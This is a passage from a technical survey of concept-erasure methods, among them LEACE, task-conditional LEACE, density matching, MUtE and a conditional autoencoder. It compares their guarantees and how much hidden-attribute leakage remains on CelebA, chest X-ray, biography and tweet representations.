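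In the example, δ is (0.6, 2) and the fraction is half the second number. LEACE therefore sets the second number to zero and subtracts 0.3 from the first for men and adds 0.3 for women:

| Candidate | Share of own group | Original vector | First number after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable man | 60% | (1, 1) | 0.7 |
| Unsuitable man | 40% | (−1, 1) | −1.3 |
| Suitable woman | 30% | (1, −1) | 1.3 |
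| Unsuitable woman | 70% | (−1, −1) | −0.7 |

Both groups now average −0.1, and a logistic gender classifier trained on these numbers gives everyone the same probability. But the four numbers are all different, so a nonlinear attacker can identify everyone's gender. Even the linear rule "guess man below −1" is right 70% of the time. The guarantee does not rule this out because it covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not one.

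### Classifiers with more than two classes

Developers often erase an attribute and then train a linear classifier for some task on the result, hoping its predictions will be free of the attribute. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) examined when this works in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*.

Suppose there are two task classes and the attacker may output only two fixed probabilities, so that in effect only its accuracy counts. Guessing the attribute from a linear classifier's yes-or-no prediction then amounts to applying a linear rule to the original vector. If no such rule can guess the attribute, it can't be guessed from the prediction either. The limit on the attacker's outputs matters, as the hiring example shows. Men and women have equal averages there, yet a cut-off at zero shortlists 60% of the men and 30% of the women. The theorem does not cover this case, because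 a simple linear rule already guesses gender with 70% accuracy.

With more classes, the hope can fail completely. Ravfogel and colleagues use the pattern of the four-point example, where opposite quadrants of a plane share the same attribute value. This pattern can defeat linear attackers, but a four-class classifier with the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) can tell which quadrant a point is in, which reveals the attribute. This is possible because choosing the highest of four scores is not a linear operation, even though each boundary between two classes is a straight line.

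They extend this to any number of regions, provided that everyone in a region has the same attribute value. Occupation classifiers for biographies have 28 classes, which is more than enough for such a pattern. But the theorem only proves that a leaking classifier exists, and ordinary training to predict occupations may never produce one.

### Erasing overall or within each task label

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (November 2026) asked what LEACE achieves when a hospital shares image vectors for one approved task and wants to hide another attribute of the patients. They separated what the task label already reveals about that attribute from conditional leakage, which is the extra information the vectors give about it among patients with the same label.

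Their central theorem says that a representation cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each label if the attribute is associated with the task and some linear task signal survives. The proof is short. Take a linear score whose average depends only on the label: *s*₁ for suitable candidates and *s*₀ for unsuitable ones, whatever their gender. If the base rates are *p*₀ and *p*₁, the two groups' average scores differ by

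$$(p_0-p_1)(s_1-s_0)$$

Overall guardedness requires this to be zero. So either the base rates are equal or the score has the same average for both labels, in which case the score is useless as a linear task signal. In the table, LEACE had to give suitable men 0.7 and suitable women 1.3 to equalise the groups' averages, so the score now differs between men and women with the same label.

Even making the erased vectors fully statistically independent of the attribute does not prevent this. He and colleagues prove that if such vectors are still informative about a task associated with the attribute, they must reveal the attribute to someone who knows the task label. The attribute can also leak when base rates are equal, because differences between the attribute groups within the two labels can cancel out in the overall average.

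Erasure also predictably harms linear task classifiers. In the example, the distance between a suitable man and an unsuitable woman shrinks from 2 to 1.4, while the distance between a suitable woman and an unsuitable man grows to 2.6. The first kind of pair is more common, so in noisy data the ranking of candidates tends to get worse overall.

He and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" and "blond hair". They used four image encoders and 85 pairs of labels, with one label in each pair as the task and the other as the attribute to hide. After LEACE, a linear classifier trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 (chance) for the hidden attribute, as the formula guarantees. On photographs of new people, linear classifiers reached 0.538 to 0.554 and neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. Among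 photographs with the same task label, 91.5% to 97.3% of the original margin above 0.5 remained.

They could also estimate most of the loss in advance, using only the original vectors. Their formula explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs in the loss from comparisons across groups.

The medical test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The approved task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the hidden attribute was a chest tube, which indicates that the patient has had treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives AUROC for an encoder trained on chest X-rays. The last column is for a new eraser, explained below.

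| What a classifier predicts | Original vectors | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, without knowing the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

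The LEACE vectors still contained information about treatment history that the diagnosis does not provide. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker who saw only the erased vectors predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, far above the 0.5 expected by chance. A routine check would have missed this because the attacker's AUROC across all patients was 0.804, lower than the 0.886 achieved from the diagnosis alone.

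### The task-conditional eraser

Task-conditional LEACE changes the target to two differences between patients with and without a tube, one computed among patients with a collapsed lung and one among the rest. It deletes both with the LEACE formula, removing at most two directions. The hospital needs both labels to fit the eraser, but can then apply the same fixed map to every vector without knowing the patient's diagnosis. In the hiring example, this method leaves the first number alone and replaces the second with one that depends only on suitability, so gender can be recovered only as far as suitability predicts it.

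On the X-rays, the method avoided about three quarters of LEACE's damage to the linear lung classifier, but it left conditional leakage, which it was meant to reduce, about the same. One reason is that its guarantee, like LEACE's, is linear. Another is that only about 100 of the images used for fitting showed a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to reliably estimate a direction among 768 coordinates.

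He and colleagues separated the two causes in a follow-up experiment by fitting the erasers on the same vectors that the hospital would release. Linear attackers within the two diagnosis groups scored 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after the task-conditional version. The neural attacker's score was also lower after the task-conditional version, at 0.655 compared with 0.740. With enough data, the new target does seem to help, although a score of 0.655 means that some information about the attribute still leaks.

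On CelebA, the method hurt the performance of linear task classifiers less than LEACE did, mainly for strongly associated pairs. For the most weakly associated third of the pairs, it hurt performance slightly more. Over all 85 pairs, the method's advantage was not statistically significant after He and colleagues corrected for running twelve tests.

Two related methods did no better on the X-rays. SPLINCE equalises the overall averages while preserving the covariance between the vectors and the task label. But it removes the same direction as LEACE, so a linear classifier retrained after either method can make the same predictions. In practice, the AUROC of the retrained classifiers differed by at most 0.009. Weber and colleagues' subtraction method for chest X-rays increased leakage. With the main encoder, it raised the neural attacker's score among patients with the same diagnosis from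 0.877 to 0.944. The method subtracts a different vector from patients with a tube than from patients without one, and here much of what it subtracts reflects the diagnosis. Two patients with the same diagnosis therefore end up further apart if only one of them had a tube.

### Matching whole distributions

To stop nonlinear attackers, an eraser has to make the groups' entire distributions match, since equal averages are not enough. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with a projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions. They train it to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups:

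$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2\,E[k(x,y)]$$

Here *x* and *x′* come from one group and *y* and *y′* from the other, and *k* is a similarity that is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The result is positive if members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble the other group. With the Gaussian similarity used here, the result is zero only if the two groups have identical distributions. The method works better when LEACE first removes the difference between the groups' averages.

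*MUtE* (Saillenfest, September 2026) reshapes each group's distribution into the same bell curve, the standard normal distribution. The method first predicts which group each vector belongs to. It then rotates all the vectors, finds each coordinate's percentile within the predicted group, and replaces the coordinate with the value at that percentile of the standard normal distribution. It repeats these steps 70 times for biographies and 150 times for tweets.

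Obliviator, by Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, penalises nonlinear dependence between the vectors and the attribute and rewards dependence on the original input. One version also uses the task labels. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) argue that the reward is flawed because the dependence measure can favour representations that suit its similarity function over those that retain the most information.

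Their own method, published in October 2026, replaces the reward with reconstruction. An encoder *e* compresses the vector *x*, and a decoder *d* tries to rebuild it from the compressed version and the attribute *a*. The loss has two terms:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|x_i-d(e(x_i),a_i)\big\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(x),a)$$

The first term penalises lost information. The decoder receives the attribute separately so that the encoder doesn't need to store it, as in the adversary-free method of Moyer and colleagues. The second term, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures whether examples with similar compressed vectors also tend to share the attribute. With a suitable similarity function, its value over the whole population is zero only if the compressed vectors and the attribute are independent.

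If the compressed vector *Z* is independent of the attribute *A*, then

$$I(X;Z)=H(X|A)-H(X|Z,A)$$

The first part does not depend on the encoder, so the better the decoder can rebuild *X* from *Z* and *A*, the more information *Z* retains. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and *Z* is exactly independent of *A*, *Z* preserves everything except the attribute. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping, which is false for the biographies because gender is correlated with profession. They broke this assumption in a simulation by making the attribute depend more and more on one of three hidden factors. The encoder gradually lost that factor but kept the other two, and attackers' accuracy at predicting the attribute stayed near chance.

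An encoder could also lower HSIC by shrinking its output, which removes no information. Gupta and colleagues found a similar rescaling problem in adversarial methods. Simai and colleagues prevent this by scaling every compressed vector to the same length before measuring HSIC. Information about the attribute could still go largely unpenalized if it sits in a coordinate that is tiny compared with the others.

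### Results on biographies and tweets

The table shows accuracy in percent on BERT's vectors for biographies. The papers used different attackers, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Attacker, gender | Classifier, profession |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 54.1 |
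| Obliviator, without task labels | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator, with task labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| MUtE | 53.2 | 70.2 |
| Conditional autoencoder | 54.3–56.8 | 73.3–75.4 |

Always guessing "man" would be right about 53.6% of the time. The range for the autoencoder of Simai and colleagues comes from three further kinds of attacker, tried after the main one, which beat that baseline by 0.6 to 3.1 points. For race in tweets, the same three attackers came within a point of the baseline in the sentiment task but beat it by up to 7 points in the mention task. With vectors from a Llama model, the attacker guessed gender with about 63% accuracy at a setting that kept profession accuracy at about 81%.

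Simai and colleagues trained each version five times and reported the run with the best balance between erasure and task accuracy, which favours their method a little. They also tested independence directly, by checking whether HSIC on held-out tweets was higher than with shuffled attribute labels. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test never detected any dependence. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples for the mention task and 10 of 20 for sentiment, far more than the one in 20 expected by chance. The remaining dependence is weak, but it means the condition for the guarantee was not met.

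MUtE's score of 53.2% understates how much gender information remains in the erased vectors, because Saillenfest's attackers missed some of it. Saillenfest also reports how differently a profession classifier trained on these vectors treats men and women. The differences between the rates at which it predicts each profession for the two groups add up to 0.391, down from 0.572. Half of that sum, about 0.195, is the gap in selection rates if we select everyone given a profession that the classifier predicts more often for men. By the formula (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is this gap, an attacker who saw only the predicted profession could guess gender about 60% of the time if the groups were equally large, and at least 56% of the time with the actual shares. Both figures are above 53.2%.

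Those attackers trained for at most 20 passes through the data. Saillenfest also chose the number of erasure steps by stopping when an attacker on validation data reached the baseline, so the method may have been tuned to this kind of attacker. MUtE's theory also assumes a predictor that identifies the attribute almost without error. That is plausible for gender in biographies, but attackers on the original tweet vectors identified race correctly only 88% of the time.

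### What each guarantee covers

| Method | Attackers covered | Data covered | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Linear, judged by a convex loss | The examples used for fitting | Known attribute labels |
| SPLINCE | The same as LEACE | The examples used for fitting | Task and attribute do not lie along the same direction |
| Task-conditional LEACE | Linear, among examples with the same task label | The examples used for fitting | Known task and attribute labels, with every combination present |
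| Density matching | All, if the discrepancy is exactly zero | The whole population | Some projection makes the groups match, and training finds it |
| MUtE | All, if the groups match exactly | The whole population | A perfect predictor of the attribute |
| Conditional autoencoder | All, if independence is exact | The whole population | To keep everything else: perfect reconstruction, and an attribute independent of the rest |

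INLP and R-LACE only approximate linear guardedness. LEACE achieves it exactly on the data used to fit it, but on new data the groups' averages still differ. This difference grows with the number of coordinates and shrinks with the number of examples used for fitting. The nonlinear guarantees cover every attacker, but only for an ideal result that training on a finite sample does not reach.

### Compared with adversarial debiasing

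None of these papers compared its erasure method with adversarial debiasing on the same data. Saillenfest and Lemberger say that adversarial methods don't fully remove an attribute, but they cite earlier work for this.

Newer methods appear to remove much more, though the comparison is indirect. When Shen and colleagues trained with three diverse adversaries on a frozen BERT, gender could still be recovered from biographies with 88.6% accuracy, compared with 53% to 57% for the newer methods in the table above. With the same adversaries on a frozen DeepMoji, race could be recovered from tweets with 78.8% accuracy. The figure was about 57% for density matching and 50.2% for MUtE, although MUtE was tested only with its own attackers, which were probably weak. Some of the difference may come from the data, since race and sentiment were correlated in the tweets Shen and colleagues used but balanced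 in those used in the later papers.

One likely reason for the advantage is that MMD and HSIC measure dependence directly in each batch of data, so they don't rely on an adversary keeping up with the encoder. However, the alternatives to adversarial training reduce task accuracy more. Adversarial debiasing did not lower sentiment accuracy in the experiments of Han and colleagues, whereas density matching at its strongest setting lowered it from 75.8% to about 70%, and MUtE lowered it to 71.0%.

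All of these scores come from attackers who do not know the person's task label (here, profession). Profession and gender are correlated in the biographies, so by the theorem of He and colleagues, someone who knows the profession could partly recover gender even if an eraser made the vectors fully independent of gender. If nonlinear attackers are a concern, He and colleagues recommend either restricting who can access the vectors or using nonlinear erasure within each task label, which their own method does not provide.
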